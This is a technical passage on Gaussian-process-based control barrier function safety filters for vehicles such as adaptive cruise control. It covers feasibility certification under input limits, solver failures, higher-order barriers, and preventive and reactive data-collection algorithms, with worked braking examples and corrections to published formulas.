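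For several inputs, Lederer and colleagues propose testing each input's ratio separately, which is stricter than the λ† test. Suppose two inputs have uncorrelated errors and a ratio of 0.8 each. Both fail the ratio test, but 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28 exceeds 1, so λ† is negative and using the two inputs together is certifiably safe. Uncorrelated errors partly cancel, and a bound that adds them cannot account for this.

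### Adding the input limits

The λ† test and the ratio test both assume that the input can be arbitrarily large. As βs_g approaches 0.6, the force required in the example grows without limit. At βs_g = 0.59, λ† is still negative, but the filter certifies only braking forces above 200,000 N, which would slow a 3,000 kg car at almost 7 g. The certificate may also be invalid for such a large input, because the error bound used to obtain β covers only a bounded set of inputs.

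If U is the set of allowed inputs, the correct test is to maximise the pessimistic bound over it:

M₋ = max over u in U of [μ(x,u) − βσ(x,u) + α(h(x))].

A certified safe input exists exactly when M₋ ≥ 0. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2023) define their set of certified inputs this way in *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates*. *Exploiting Differential Flatness for Efficient Learning-based Model Predictive Control* (2026) shows that a GP-based safety filter remains a second-order cone program when the input has limits.

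For one input with uncorrelated errors, no solver is necessary. If ρ ≥ 1, the pessimistic bound improves steadily with braking force, so the program only has to check full braking. If ρ < 1, the bound peaks at a force of

(s_f/s_g) · ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

and the program checks that force, or the nearest allowed one.

With an exact model, the test is a sum. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, set each actuator to whichever of its limits raises ḣ most. A safe input exists exactly when

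L_f h + α(h) + Σᵢ max(gᵢu_min,i, gᵢu_max,i) ≥ 0,

where gᵢ is the effect of input i on ḣ.

Their test also covers limits on how fast an actuator can move, by replacing its full range with the part it can reach in one control step. In their simulated aircraft, for example, each control surface has a range of 1 radian but can move only 0.02 radians per step. If a car's braking force can build up at 20,000 N per second and the filter runs at 100 Hz, a coasting car can reach only 200 N in the next step. It needs 0.34 seconds to reach 6,870 N, so a test that ignores the rate limit would certify a force that the brakes cannot yet deliver.

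A machine with several barrier functions needs a joint test, because each barrier can have a safe input even when no input satisfies them all. Suppose the barrier for the car in front requires at least 6,870 N of braking, while the barrier for a car close behind allows at most 5,000 N. For a single input, *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) subtracts the largest lower limit from the smallest upper limit. Here the difference is 5,000 − 6,870 = −1,870 N, and because it is negative, no braking force satisfies both barriers. A positive difference is the width of the range of safe inputs.

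For systems with several inputs, *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (2026) computes a "feasibility reserve". It searches for the weighting of the constraints under which their combined demand most exceeds what the actuators can supply. If demand does not exceed supply under any weighting, a safe input exists. In a learned filter, a designer can instead maximise the smallest of the pessimistic margins, which is also a convex problem. All these tests apply only to the current state, so a machine that passes now may fail a moment later.

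### Certified, undecided or ruled out

A negative M₋ can mean that the model is too uncertain, or that no allowed input is good enough. The optimistic bound separates the two. Let

M₊ = max over u in U of [μ(x,u) + βσ(x,u) + α(h(x))].

| Result | Verdict | Would data help? |
|---|---|---|
| M₋ ≥ 0 | Certified safe input | Not needed at this state |
| M₋ < 0 ≤ M₊ | Undecided | Possibly |
| M₊ < 0 | Ruled out | No |

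A ruled-out verdict means that, with the stated probability, no allowed input meets the true constraint. The remedy is to change the design, for example by using a different barrier function or rate function α. A collision may still be avoidable, because the constraint is stricter than safety requires.

Computing M₊ requires a different method from M₋ because the optimistic bound is convex in u, and solvers built to minimise convex functions generally cannot maximise them. If each input has its own lower and upper limit, the maximum always lies at a corner of the allowed set, so a program can find it by evaluating every corner. This takes 2 evaluations for one input and 16 for four.

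Capone and colleagues assume that some allowed input always meets the true constraint with a margin. If this assumption and the error bound both hold, M₊ cannot be negative. Computing M₊ is still worthwhile, because a negative value would mean that the assumption or the error bound is wrong.

The braking example gives these results for two brake limits, where the allowed inputs run from coasting to full braking:

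| βs_g | M₋ and M₊ with a 6,000 N limit | M₋ and M₊ with a 3,000 N limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −2.26, +5.83: undecided | −2.26, +1.96: undecided |
| 0.3 | −0.27, +3.47: undecided | −1.23, +0.83: undecided |
| 0.1 | +0.82, +2.38: certified | −0.78, +0.38: undecided |
| Exact model | +1.60: certified | −0.20: ruled out |

With the 6,000 N limit and βs_g = 0.3, λ† is negative, but the brakes can't deliver the required 6,870 N. This is a good state for collecting data. If the estimates stay the same, reducing βs_g to 0.25 is enough for the filter to certify full braking.

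The car needs an estimated 3,330 N of braking force, so with the 3,000 N limit, full braking would miss the constraint by 0.2 m/s. More data can lead to a certified input only if they show that this estimate is too pessimistic. Unless the estimate shifts, the verdict changes to ruled out only when the error allowance at full braking drops below 0.2 m/s. Data on braking alone cannot reduce the allowance that far, because the drift alone contributes 0.5 m/s. When the verdict is undecided and the best estimate is that every allowed input misses the constraint, a designer should prepare another remedy while the machine collects data.

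If the test leaves out the input limits, it can never rule out a safe input. As long as the effect of the input is uncertain, the optimistic bound grows indefinitely as the input grows, so M₊ is never negative. A controller that switches to data collection whenever the filter is infeasible could then keep collecting data even when no safe input exists within the limits.

### When the solver fails

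A solver's numerical failure is separate from all three verdicts. Autenrieb and colleagues tested solvers on 2,560 random filter problems with exact models and input limits, of which 1,920 were feasible. A standard interior-point solver failed on seven of the feasible problems. All seven were close to the limit of what the actuators could achieve, where a filter is about to lose its last safe input. A supervisor that treats every solver failure as infeasibility would have switched modes in all seven cases, even though a safe input existed. A standard active-set solver and the paper's own algorithm solved all 1,920 feasible problems.

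Rounding can also cause the opposite error, making an input appear to satisfy the constraint when it narrowly misses. Autenrieb and colleagues therefore propose checking the solver's answer separately with interval arithmetic, which gives guaranteed lower and upper limits for each calculation. The program accepts an input only if the lower limit of its margin is non-negative, and declares the problem infeasible only if the upper limit of the best possible margin is negative. It labels all other cases "unresolved".

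The same approach works for a learned filter. If M₋ is so close to zero that rounding could change its sign, the input that attains M₋ violates the constraint by at most the rounding error. Applying that input and repeating the test at the next step is more sensible than starting to collect data. Requiring M₋ to exceed a small positive number avoids most of these cases and has little downside. The interval check accounts only for errors in the calculation, so β still has to account for errors in the model.

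### The 2021 cruise-control experiment

Castañeda and colleagues measured the model error in their cruise-control simulation by dividing the change in h over a sampling interval by its length, then subtracting the ḣ that the assumed model predicted.

In the first episode, a controller based on the assumed model drove the car until it broke the headway rule. The robust filter, trained on those data, controlled the car in later episodes. Whenever an episode ended early, its data were added to the GP and a new episode began. After seven episodes and 189 measurements, the car completed a whole run without the filter becoming infeasible, and it behaved almost as it would under a controller that used the true dynamics. The set of states where the filter was feasible grew as data were added, as the theory predicts.

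Each solve took 7.4 ± 4.2 milliseconds on a laptop. A filter running at 100 Hz has 10 milliseconds per step, so a solve one standard deviation slower than average would miss the deadline. The single-input tests need only a few arithmetic operations after the GP prediction, so a program can run them first and have their result even if the solver doesn't finish in time.

### Barriers of higher order

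With a fixed-gap barrier such as h = z − 30, wheel force directly affects only the second derivative of h. Aali and Liu (2024), in *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes*, extend the learned filter to such cases. With two linear rate functions, k₁h and k₂h, the constraint becomes

ḧ + (k₁ + k₂)ḣ + k₁k₂h ≥ 0.

The method requires linear rate functions. Aali and Liu prove that only linear rate functions let the model's error separate into a weighted sum of the errors in the derivatives of h. A GP can learn this sum as one number that is linear in the input, and the constraint is again a cone.

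The earlier tests then apply with the symbols redefined. The symbol a is now the left side of the new constraint at zero input, w is the effect of the input on ḧ, and s_f covers the combined error of the drift terms.

The sufficient condition printed in Aali and Liu's paper requires every eigenvalue of F to be negative, which is impossible with two or more inputs because wwᵀ is then zero in some direction and F is positive there. Their proof uses only one negative eigenvalue, so the correct condition is λ† < 0, as before. The mistake does not affect their simulations, which have one input each.

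In the first simulation, the assumed mass was 825 kg but the true mass was 3,300 kg, and the assumed speed of the front car was 16 m/s but the true speed was 14 m/s. The printed coefficients, 4 and 3.75, correspond to k₁ = 1.5 and k₂ = 2.5, so the 2 m/s error in ḣ alone shifts the constraint by 8 m/s². A filter based on the assumed model broke the 30 m limit after about 7 seconds, while the learned filter, with 119 measurements, kept to it. In the second simulation, a car's active suspension had to keep the body's vertical movement below 6 cm, although the true masses, springs and damper were all 2.25 times the assumed values. The learned filter kept to this limit too, after 174 measurements.

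Higher-order barriers require better data. Aali and Liu estimate the derivatives from differences between successive measurements, which amplifies noise. If each distance reading has an independent error of 1 cm and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the error in ḧ is about 2.4 m/s². Braking the 3,300 kg car with 1,000 N changes ḧ by only 0.3 m/s².

The guarantee also requires ḣ + k₁h ≥ 0 at the start, which a feasible filter does not ensure. A car closing at 10 m/s with k₁ = 1.5 must start with h at least 6.7 m. If the model overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the starting check would pass at 5.3 m, so this check also needs a pessimistic bound.

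## Collecting data before the filter becomes infeasible

A controller can avoid running out of certified inputs by keeping the model's uncertainty low for at least one safe input direction. It checks this uncertainty at every step. When the uncertainty gets too close to the limit, the controller applies a test input in the safe direction, measures the response, updates the model and returns to normal filtering. For the car, this means pressing the brake briefly while the road ahead is still clear.

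Castañeda and colleagues proposed this method for barrier functions in 2022. Lederer and colleagues later addressed two weaknesses: the test inputs may have to be extremely large, and the updates may occur infinitely often.

### What ordinary driving data can teach

A measurement of ḣ shows the combined effect of the drift and the input. If the model's errors in the two are uncorrelated beforehand, a measurement with input u changes the actuation uncertainty at that state from s_g to σ_g, where

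1/σ_g² = 1/s_g² + u²/(s_f² + σₙ²).

Here s_f is the drift uncertainty before the measurement and σₙ is the noise. The input is squared, so braking at 3,000 N adds 36 times as much to the right side as a throttle force of 500 N, and coasting adds nothing.

Repeating the same input averages out the noise but can't separate the drift from the input's effect. 1/σ_g² never exceeds 1/s_g² + u²/s_f², no matter how many measurements the car takes at one input u.

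In this invented example, each kilonewton of braking raises ḣ by an estimated 0.6 m/s, as in the previous section. The initial error allowances are βs_f = 0.5 m/s and βs_g = 0.7 m/s per kN, with β fixed at 3 and noise of 0.05 m/s. All measurements are at nearly the same state.

| Data | Allowance βσ_g (m/s per kN) |
|---|---|
| Any amount of coasting | 0.70 |
| Any amount of cruising at 500 N | at least 0.57 |
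| One measurement at 3,000 N of braking | 0.17 |
| A long period of coasting, then one measurement at 3,000 N of braking | 0.05 |

Cruising leaves the allowance just below the estimated effect of 0.6, so λ† is only slightly negative, and one braking measurement does far better. The last row shows that coasting data are useful in combination with braking data, because the model can use them to estimate how much of the slowdown came from the drift. Lederer and colleagues write that adding a zero-input measurement to an existing data set leaves the estimate of g and its uncertainty unchanged, but this is true only if the existing data contain no informative inputs nearby. A designer can therefore make coasting data useful by briefly releasing the throttle before each brake test.

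### The algorithm of Castañeda and colleagues

The algorithm uses λ†, the smallest eigenvalue of F = β²Σ − wwᵀ, as its measure of how well the model knows a safe direction. At every step, the controller does the following:

1. It computes λ† at the current state.
2. If λ† is below −ε, where ε is a small positive number, it applies the output of the robust filter.
3. Otherwise, it applies a test input along the eigenvector e†, with the sign that raises ḣ, and adds the measured response to the data.
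4. Every τ seconds, it also adds a measurement of whatever input it is applying, to improve the model for the task.

(The 2022 paper writes the threshold as ε and makes ε negative.)

With several inputs, e† is close to the direction Σ⁻¹w when λ† is close to zero. If the errors are uncorrelated, this direction divides each input's estimated effect by the variance of that estimate. If two inputs have the same estimated effect but one estimate has twice the standard deviation, the test uses four times as much of the better-known input. The algorithm therefore keeps refining its estimate along one reliable direction and may never learn what the other inputs do.

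The threshold ε must also be small enough. Since λ† can't fall below −‖w‖², no amount of data can turn off the trigger at a state where ‖w‖² ≤ ε. For a 3,300 kg car, w is about 0.55 m/s per kN, so ε must be well below 0.30 (m/s per kN)², or 3 × 10⁻⁷ with force in newtons.

### The invariance theorem and its assumptions

Castañeda and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their algorithm keeps the safe set forward invariant with probability at least 1 − δ. Their proof relies on λ† changing continuously with the state for a fixed data set, so it reaches −ε before it reaches zero. A safe direction still exists then, and a large enough input along it meets the safety constraint. The same input also reduces the uncertainty in that direction, so λ† stays negative after the update. The filter is therefore always feasible, and every input the controller applies satisfies the true constraint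 as long as the error bound holds.

The first assumption is that h is a valid CBF for the true machine. The second is that λ† is negative at the start. The third is that the input always affects ḣ directly (relative degree one), both on the true machine and in the model's estimate. The fourth is that the estimate after each update still has some component along the old safe direction. The fifth is that the model and the nominal controller are smooth. The paper also puts no limits on the input.

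Because of the second assumption, the method needs prior knowledge even when it needs no prior data. Before the first measurement, w comes from the assumed model and the error allowance comes from the GP's prior. The allowance must be smaller than the estimated effect for λ† to be negative, but large enough to cover the actual error. With the masses from the 2021 simulation, the assumed effect is 1.09 m/s per kN and the true effect is 0.55, so the initial allowance βs_g must lie between 0.55 and 1.09. More generally, the engineer must know which direction is safe, and the error in the estimated effect of the input must be smaller than the estimate itself.

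The theorem covers only the time interval on which the controlled machine has a unique trajectory. The proof shows that this interval is longer than zero, but not how long it is. Lederer and colleagues list this among the method's limitations.

### Why the test input can be enormous

The proof assumes the controller can choose a test input as large as it needs. Lederer and colleagues object that the analysis therefore does not hold when the input is limited. The braking example shows how serious this problem is.

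Suppose the trigger fires at λ† = −0.01, with an estimated effect of 0.6 m/s per kN. The error allowance is then √(0.36 − 0.01) ≈ 0.592, so the true effect is only guaranteed to be at least 0.008. If the effect is that small, the test must reduce the allowance to about 0.004 to keep λ† negative. With the drift uncertainty and noise from the earlier example, doing this in a single measurement requires a braking force of more than 120,000 N, which would slow a 3,000 kg car at over 4 g.

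An engineer usually knows that the true effect is unlikely to be that small. If the loaded car never weighs more than 3,600 kg, each kilonewton of braking raises ḣ by at least 0.5 m/s. An allowance of 0.25 is then enough, and the test needs only 1,900 N. A reliable weight limit therefore reduces the required force by a factor of more than 60.

The required force also grows in proportion to β. With the multiplier of 917 from the earlier calculation, the same test would require more than 160,000 N even if the drift were known exactly. A practical system needs either a much tighter error bound or many measurements per test.

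### Simulations of the original algorithm

Castañeda and colleagues tested the algorithm on the cruise-control task from the first section. The car starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind the front car, so h is 64 m and the safety constraint is inactive for some time.

| Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Filter based on the assumed model, without learning | Broke the headway rule |
| Robust filter with periodic measurements only | Became infeasible once the constraint was active, then broke the rule |
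| Full algorithm without prior data | Kept the rule, but braked from time to time on the clear road |
| Full algorithm with good prior data | Kept the rule without any test braking |

Periodic sampling failed because it measured only the inputs that the task required. The full algorithm also took braking measurements, each of which enlarged the region of speeds and gaps where λ† was negative. The model therefore already had enough braking data when the car had to slow down.

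The periodic controller in the experiment lacked both the trigger and the test braking, so the result doesn't show whether a fixed schedule of brake tests would have worked as well. A fixed schedule would be simpler to build, but it would waste tests when the model is already accurate and could miss a sudden rise in uncertainty.

The repeated braking may also be partly an artefact of the model. The real car's mass is constant, so one good brake test could in principle determine the effect of braking for the whole drive. But with an ordinary local kernel, each measurement reduces the GP's uncertainty only at similar speeds and gaps, so the uncertainty grows again as the car moves on. If an engineer knows that the gap does not change how the brakes work, removing the gap from the kernel for g would reduce the number of tests.

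The later version, *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, adds an example of a vehicle with two inputs, yaw rate and acceleration. The vehicle had to visit four target points around a circular obstacle of radius 3 m, with the target changing every 2.5 seconds. The true vehicle moved twice as fast as the assumed model predicted for a given speed setting and turned 1.5 times as fast for a given steering command. The assumed model also left out drag and ground slope. A filter based on this model let the vehicle leave the safe set, while the full algorithm kept it inside without prior data. When the trigger fired, the vehicle steered away from the obstacle and slowed down more.

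This result is encouraging evidence for machines with several inputs, but the theorem does not cover the simulation, which limited the yaw rate to 2 rad/s and the acceleration to 1 m/s². The theorem assumes no input limits. The barrier function also violates the relative-degree assumption when the vehicle heads directly away from the obstacle's centre, because small changes in steering or speed then have no immediate effect on ḣ. Such a state is safe, but λ† cannot be negative there if the model's estimate is accurate, so the trigger would fire and no measurement could clear it. A designer can avoid this by skipping the test whenever the filter certifies a zero input with a large margin.

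### A test input of known size

Lederer and colleagues make the test input finite by assuming that the designer knows a positive lower bound g_min on g. They consider systems of the form

dx/dt = Ax + b(f(x) + g(x)u),

where A and b are known and f and g are not. In the car example, f and g describe the acceleration, so g_min corresponds to the heaviest possible load.

Their trigger fires when the ratio of the estimated g to its error allowance falls to 1 + ε:

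μ_g/(βσ_g) ≤ 1 + ε.

The controller then passes the robust filter's output through an excitation filter. If the output's size is at least a minimum, u_min, the controller applies it unchanged because it is already informative enough. Otherwise, the controller applies an input of size u_min in the safe direction. Strong acceleration therefore counts as a useful measurement, and the car brakes only when its ordinary inputs are too small. This approach works only if the throttle and brake behave alike.

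The ratio must exceed 1 at the start, but it is zero before any data arrive because the method uses a prior mean of zero for g. Lederer and colleagues suggest either choosing a suitable prior or taking a few measurements with a controller known to be safe near the starting point. They gave the model one measurement before starting their simulation.

### Recomputing the minimum input

The controller aims to raise the ratio to 1 + ε + γ with one measurement, where γ is a positive gap between the trigger and the target. It has to choose the input before it sees the measurement, so it does not know what the new estimate μ_g will be. It knows only that the true g is at least g_min and that the estimate will be within βσ_g of the truth. In the worst case, μ_g = g_min − βσ_g and the ratio is

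(g_min − βσ_g)/(βσ_g) = g_min/(βσ_g) − 1.

To reach the target, βσ_g must be no larger than g_min/(2 + ε + γ). Inserting this into the formula for the effect of one measurement gives

u_min² = (s_f² + σₙ²) [ (β(2 + ε + γ)/g_min)² − 1/s_g² ].

If the right side is negative, the prior is already accurate enough and no test is necessary.

This recomputed formula differs from the one in the 2024 text by Lederer and colleagues. Their formula has 1 + ε + γ where the worst case requires 2 + ε + γ, and it omits a factor of s_g² from the denominator. Both points are worth checking in any version used for implementation.

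The first difference is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose g_min, s_g and s_f all equal 1, β = 3, the noise is 0.1 and ε + γ = 0.5. The printed formula gives an input of 4.4, which guarantees a ratio of only 0.5, but the filter needs a ratio above 1. The corrected formula gives an input of 7.5, which guarantees the intended ratio of 1.5. With the same correction, the floor s in their error bound must satisfy βs ≤ g_min/(2 + ε + γ).

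The missing s_g² has no effect in this example because s_g = 1, but it matters in SI units. In the paper's cruise-control simulation, s_g = 0.0004, s_f = 0.1, the noise is 0.01, g_min = 1/2,000, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.5. If speeds span 30 m/s and gaps span 100 m, the paper's error bound gives β ≈ 17.9. The printed formula then gives a test force of about 2.5 N, while the corrected one gives about 9,700 N. The simulations probably used a correctly scaled formula, because the test inputs in one of them visibly slowed the car.

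A force of 9,700 N slows the simulated car at 6 m/s² or more, which is an emergency stop. Most of that force is needed only because the drift is uncertain. If the car takes one coasting measurement at nearly the same speed and gap just before the test, the drift uncertainty falls to roughly the noise level and the required force drops to about 1,400 N.

A controller can account for such data automatically by using the current uncertainties instead of the prior ones. If s_f and s_g are the current standard deviations and c is the covariance between the two errors, a measurement at input u reduces the variance of g to

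s_g² − (c + s_g²u)²/(s_f² + 2cu + s_g²u² + σₙ²).

The controller can evaluate this formula before the test and search for the smallest safe input that achieves the required accuracy. It should search both signs of u, because c can make one sign more informative than the other.

### Preventing infinitely frequent updates

A trigger can in principle fire infinitely often in a finite time, which control engineers call Zeno behaviour. If the pauses between updates last 1 second, then ½, then ¼ and so on, infinitely many updates occur within 2 seconds. A theorem about the controller would then cover only those 2 seconds. On a real computer, the trigger would fire at every step, so the car would brake continuously.

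The proof by Castañeda and colleagues doesn't rule out the trigger firing again immediately after an update, because it shows that λ† is then negative but not that it has fallen below −ε.

The gap γ prevents updates from occurring arbitrarily close together. After an update, the ratio is at least 1 + ε + γ, and the next update can't occur until it has fallen to 1 + ε. Lederer and colleagues show that at least γ/L seconds must pass between updates, where L is the fastest rate at which the ratio can change. For example, if γ = 0.5 and the ratio falls by at most 2 per second, updates are at least 0.25 seconds apart. This result depends on the corrected minimum input. With the printed factor, the guaranteed ratio after an update is only ε + γ, which can be below the trigger.

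The number of updates in any finite time is now limited, so the designer can divide the permitted failure probability among them, as the error bound of Lederer and colleagues requires. A larger γ means fewer updates but stronger test inputs. For a passenger car, many gentle brake tests may be better than a few violent ones, while a machine with a slow computer may need fewer, stronger tests.

The same idea applies to the λ† trigger. A designer can set the trigger to fire at −ε and choose a test input strong enough to bring λ† down to, say, −3ε. Calculating that input in advance again requires a lower bound on its true effect.

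### Simulations with the ratio trigger

Lederer and colleagues tested their method on the same task with a car of 1,650 kg. They made the problem harder by letting the effect of the wheel force vary with speed by up to a factor of three. In the continuous-time version, the car needed 116 measurements to stay safe, and its speed and gap were almost identical to those under a controller using the exact dynamics. When the model was updated periodically without an excitation filter, the robust filter became infeasible after about 6 seconds, and the car then broke the headway rule.

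The effect on performance is small partly because the setting is idealised. In the continuous-time theory, the controller can apply a test input for an infinitely short time, so it gains information without slowing the car. With a time step of 0.01 seconds and force limited to 20,000 N, the car needed 77 measurements and stayed safe, but it never reached its desired speed of 24 m/s, even on the clear road. Braking during the tests and an extra safety margin for the time between steps held it back. With a step of 0.0001 seconds, the gap was almost the same as in the continuous-time result.

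The 116 measurements fell mostly within the first 13 seconds, or about nine per second. The kernel probably explains this high rate. Its length-scale for g was 2 in both speed and gap, so a measurement lost much of its value once the gap had changed by a few metres. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 2 m in 0.2 seconds. Yet the true g in this simulation depends only on speed, so most of the changes that made old data seem irrelevant had no effect on the brakes.

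For each of several settings, the researchers also ran 100 simulations with randomly varied starting states and speeds, and counted the updates in the first 8 seconds. Longer length-scales reduced the number of updates, as expected from this explanation. Increasing γ also reduced the number of updates, but made the test inputs stronger. More sensor noise had the same two effects, because the controller compensates for noise by using stronger test inputs.

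A larger prior uncertainty s_g also led to fewer updates. The paper's explanation is that the minimum input grows with s_g. In the corrected formula, though, the minimum input hardly changes once s_g is large. With the values above, doubling s_g raises it by less than 0.1 per cent. The cause of the trend is therefore unclear, and a designer should not count on the trend when choosing the prior.

### Drift uncertainty and input limits

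Both triggers account only for actuation uncertainty. Lederer and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the drift still makes the filter require stronger inputs, and they leave designing a second trigger for it to future work.

When inputs are limited, that gap can make the filter infeasible without warning. In the braking example from the previous section, the car needs 3,330 N of braking under an exact model. If the effect of braking is known exactly but the drift allowance is still 0.5 m/s, the filter requires 4,170 N. A car that can brake with at most 4,000 N then has no certified input, even though λ† is clearly negative and the ratio is as large as it can be.

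A designer can address this problem by also computing M₋, the best pessimistic margin within the input limits, and collecting data when M₋ gets close to zero. In this example, the right test is to release the brake and throttle, because coasting measures the drift directly. But the car has to do this earlier, while the gap is still large enough for coasting to be safe.

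## Collecting data after the filter has become infeasible

The preventive methods need a model that already identifies a safe direction when the machine starts. A model with a prior mean of zero doesn't, because its initial estimate of the effect of braking is zero. Capone and colleagues designed their reactive method for this situation. Their controller explores only when the robust filter becomes infeasible, and it returns to the filter once the new data make it feasible again. The paper describes the method as the first to guarantee safety from a zero-mean model without a backup controller.

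### The algorithm step by step

The method assumes that at every state some allowed input meets the true safety constraint with at least ε to spare. The filter keeps half of this slack as a safety margin, and the other half leaves room for model error. The controller works as follows:

1. While filtering, it checks whether the largest pessimistic bound over the allowed inputs, max(μ − βσ), is strictly greater than −α(h) + ε/2.
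2. If so, it applies the allowed input closest to the nominal command that satisfies μ − βσ ≥ −α(h) + ε/2.
3. If not, it finds the allowed input with the largest optimistic bound, μ + βσ.
4. It applies this input for a fixed period Δt.
5. It takes a noisy measurement of the rate of change of every state variable at the start of the period, and pairs it with the input.
6. After Δt, it adds the measurement to the data, updates the model and returns to step 1.

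(The printed listing joins the new measurement to the data with an intersection sign, which should be a union.)

Step 4 only requires the exploratory controller to produce the chosen input at the moment of measurement and to vary smoothly with the state afterwards. Capone and colleagues hold the input constant in their simulations.

If each input has its own limits, step 3 can always choose a corner of the allowed set, as in the earlier calculation of M₊. For a car, this means full braking or full throttle. The exploratory input is then as strong as the limits allow, which makes it informative but rough.

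The paper's βσ is wider than necessary because it multiplies the combined error of all state variables by the steepest slope of h. For the car's barrier, h = z − 1.8v, a designer can instead add 1.8 times the error bound for acceleration to the error bound for the gap's rate of change. This sum is never larger than βσ and holds under the same assumptions, so the filter can stay feasible for longer.

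### Why the switch comes before infeasibility

Capone and colleagues have the controller switch to data collection when the filter loses strict feasibility, which happens when the best input only just meets the constraint. If the controller waited until no input passed the check, the filter's output would be undefined at the moment of the switch. Before the switch, the filter's output changes smoothly enough for the machine to have a single well-defined trajectory.

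In the braking example, the car closes at 6 m/s, and each kilonewton of braking raises ḣ by an estimated 0.6 m/s with an error allowance of 0.7. The drift allowance and ε are both 0.5 m/s. At the limit, h = 6.51 m, the only force that passes the check is 1,190 N of braking. If the nominal controller commands throttle, the filter applies the smallest braking force that passes. This force rises from 560 N to 1,190 N over the last 4 cm before the limit, in about 7 milliseconds, and more than half of the rise comes in the final 1.3 cm.

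The 2023 version by Capone and colleagues has no ε/2 margin and explores only once the set of certified inputs is empty. With the margin, some inputs still pass the plain safety check when the algorithm switches to data collection. In the example, they range from coasting to about 4,700 N of braking. The algorithm applies the input with the highest optimistic bound instead of choosing among them.

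A designer could first test the strongest force that still passes. In the previous section's example, one measurement at 3,000 N of braking cut the allowance from 0.70 to 0.17 m/s per kN. The theorem by Capone and colleagues doesn't cover this variant, but the test input would be certified safe. The designer would then need optimistic exploration only when no informative input passes.

### The link to bandit problems

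In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts and has to earn money while finding out which machine is best. One well-known strategy is to play the machine with the highest optimistic estimate. That machine may be the best, and if it isn't, playing it brings the estimate down. The 2009 paper *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* applied this idea to functions modelled by a GP.

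In the safety problem, each allowed input corresponds to a slot machine and ḣ to its payout. The controller only needs to find an input that the filter can certify, not necessarily the best one. It can't repeat a trial under the same conditions because the system's state keeps changing, so it relies on the kernel to use data from earlier states to predict ḣ at the current one.

A short calculation shows why every exploratory input is informative. Suppose the error bound holds. Some allowed input has a true ḣ of at least −α(h) + ε, and the chosen input has the highest optimistic bound, so

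μ + βσ ≥ −α(h) + ε.

The controller explores only when no input passes with room to spare, so for the same input

μ − βσ ≤ −α(h) + ε/2.

Subtracting the two gives 2βσ ≥ ε/2, or βσ ≥ ε/4. With ε = 0.5 m/s, the error allowance for the chosen input is at least 0.125 m/s. If the input performs as well as the optimistic bound, it satisfies the safety constraint, and on the boundary it raises h. If it does worse, the measurement corrects the model. The allowance can be this large for only a limited number of measurements, so exploration eventually ends.

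Choosing the input with the highest pessimistic bound instead could leave the controller stuck. Suppose the car has h = 4 m, a closing speed of 6 m/s and a force limit of 6,000 N in both directions. The drift allowance is again 0.5 m/s, but the estimated effect of force is now zero, with an allowance of 0.7 m/s per kN. The true effect is 0.6 m/s per kN. The table shows ḣ + α(h), which must not be negative.

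| Input | Pessimistic | Estimate | Optimistic | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking | −6.2 | −2.0 | +2.2 | +1.6 |
| Coasting | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 |
| Full throttle | −6.2 | −2.0 | +2.2 | −5.6 |

A controller that maximizes the pessimistic bound would coast towards the car in front, which violates the constraint and gives no information about the brakes. The estimates are all equal, so they can't guide the choice either.

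### One exploratory input can lower h

Full braking and full throttle share the highest optimistic bound in the table, so the algorithm may accelerate towards the car in front. Capone and colleagues state in the 2023 version that exploration takes priority over safety while the filter is infeasible. No guarantee applies to an individual exploratory input.

At full throttle, h falls at 9.6 m/s, so it drops by 0.1 mm over 10⁻⁵ seconds and by about 10 cm over 0.01 seconds. But if throttle and brake share one coefficient, mistakenly applying full throttle still provides information about braking. With β = 3 and measurement noise of 0.05 m/s, a single measurement at full throttle is enough to certify full braking at nearly the same state, with a margin of 0.49 m/s. A measurement at full braking would have given a margin of 1.45 m/s. Both margins exceed the required ε/2 = 0.25 m/s.

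The remaining distance to the boundary protects the machine. Whenever the filter is working and α(h) is below ε/2, the constraint forces h to rise. With α(h) = h per second and ε = 0.5 m/s, the filter alone never takes the car from above h = 0.25 m to below it, so the last 25 cm are a reserve for exploration. If the car is closing at 2 m/s when it reaches this reserve, full throttle lowers h at 5.6 m/s and uses up the reserve in about 45 milliseconds. The theorem therefore requires Δt to be short enough for the model to learn what it needs before the reserve runs out.

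### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem guarantees that the machine stays safe with probability at least 1 − δ and stops collecting data after a finite number of measurements. It requires the machine to start in a state where α(h) is at least ε, which in the example means a margin of half a metre. It also requires three pieces of prior knowledge.

A barrier function with slack requires some allowed input to satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h) + ε at every state. Requiring this of a car means assuming that its brakes are strong enough, although its dynamics are supposed to be unknown. With a limit of 6,000 N and a mass of 3,000 kg, full braking raises ḣ by 3.6 m/s. A slack of 0.5 m/s then exists only where the closing speed, in metres per second, is at most h + 3.1, with h in metres. A car closing at 10 m/s with h = 5 m is outside this region, and exploring there cannot supply the missing braking force.

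The 2023 version gives a way to add slack to a valid barrier function that has none. With α(h) = ah, replacing h by h + ε/a adds a slack of ε, provided that the original condition also holds in the slightly larger safe set. For a = 1 per second and ε = 0.5 m/s, the designer first finds a valid barrier for a headway rule half a metre stricter than the real one, and the method then guarantees the real rule.

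Capone and colleagues say that in practice the barrier only has to be valid in the part of the safe set that the machine visits. They suggest starting in a region that is easy to control and expanding it as the model improves. They also suggest imposing the worst case over several candidate barrier functions. They give no proof for either suggestion.

The designer must know an upper bound on how fast the state can change under any allowed input. A tighter bound allows a longer Δt. The paper suggests lowering the bound by restricting the inputs, but restricting the brakes also reduces the slack. Limiting the throttle doesn't reduce the slack if braking is what keeps the car safe, and it makes a wrong guess less harmful. Limiting the throttle to 2,000 N also breaks the tie in the table, because its optimistic bound falls to about −0.5 and the algorithm chooses full braking.

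The error bound requires a known norm bound for each component of the dynamics. In the abstract of the published version, Capone and colleagues limit their safety claim to systems in a function space with such bounds. The 2023 version also required Gaussian noise, a condition the later version relaxes.

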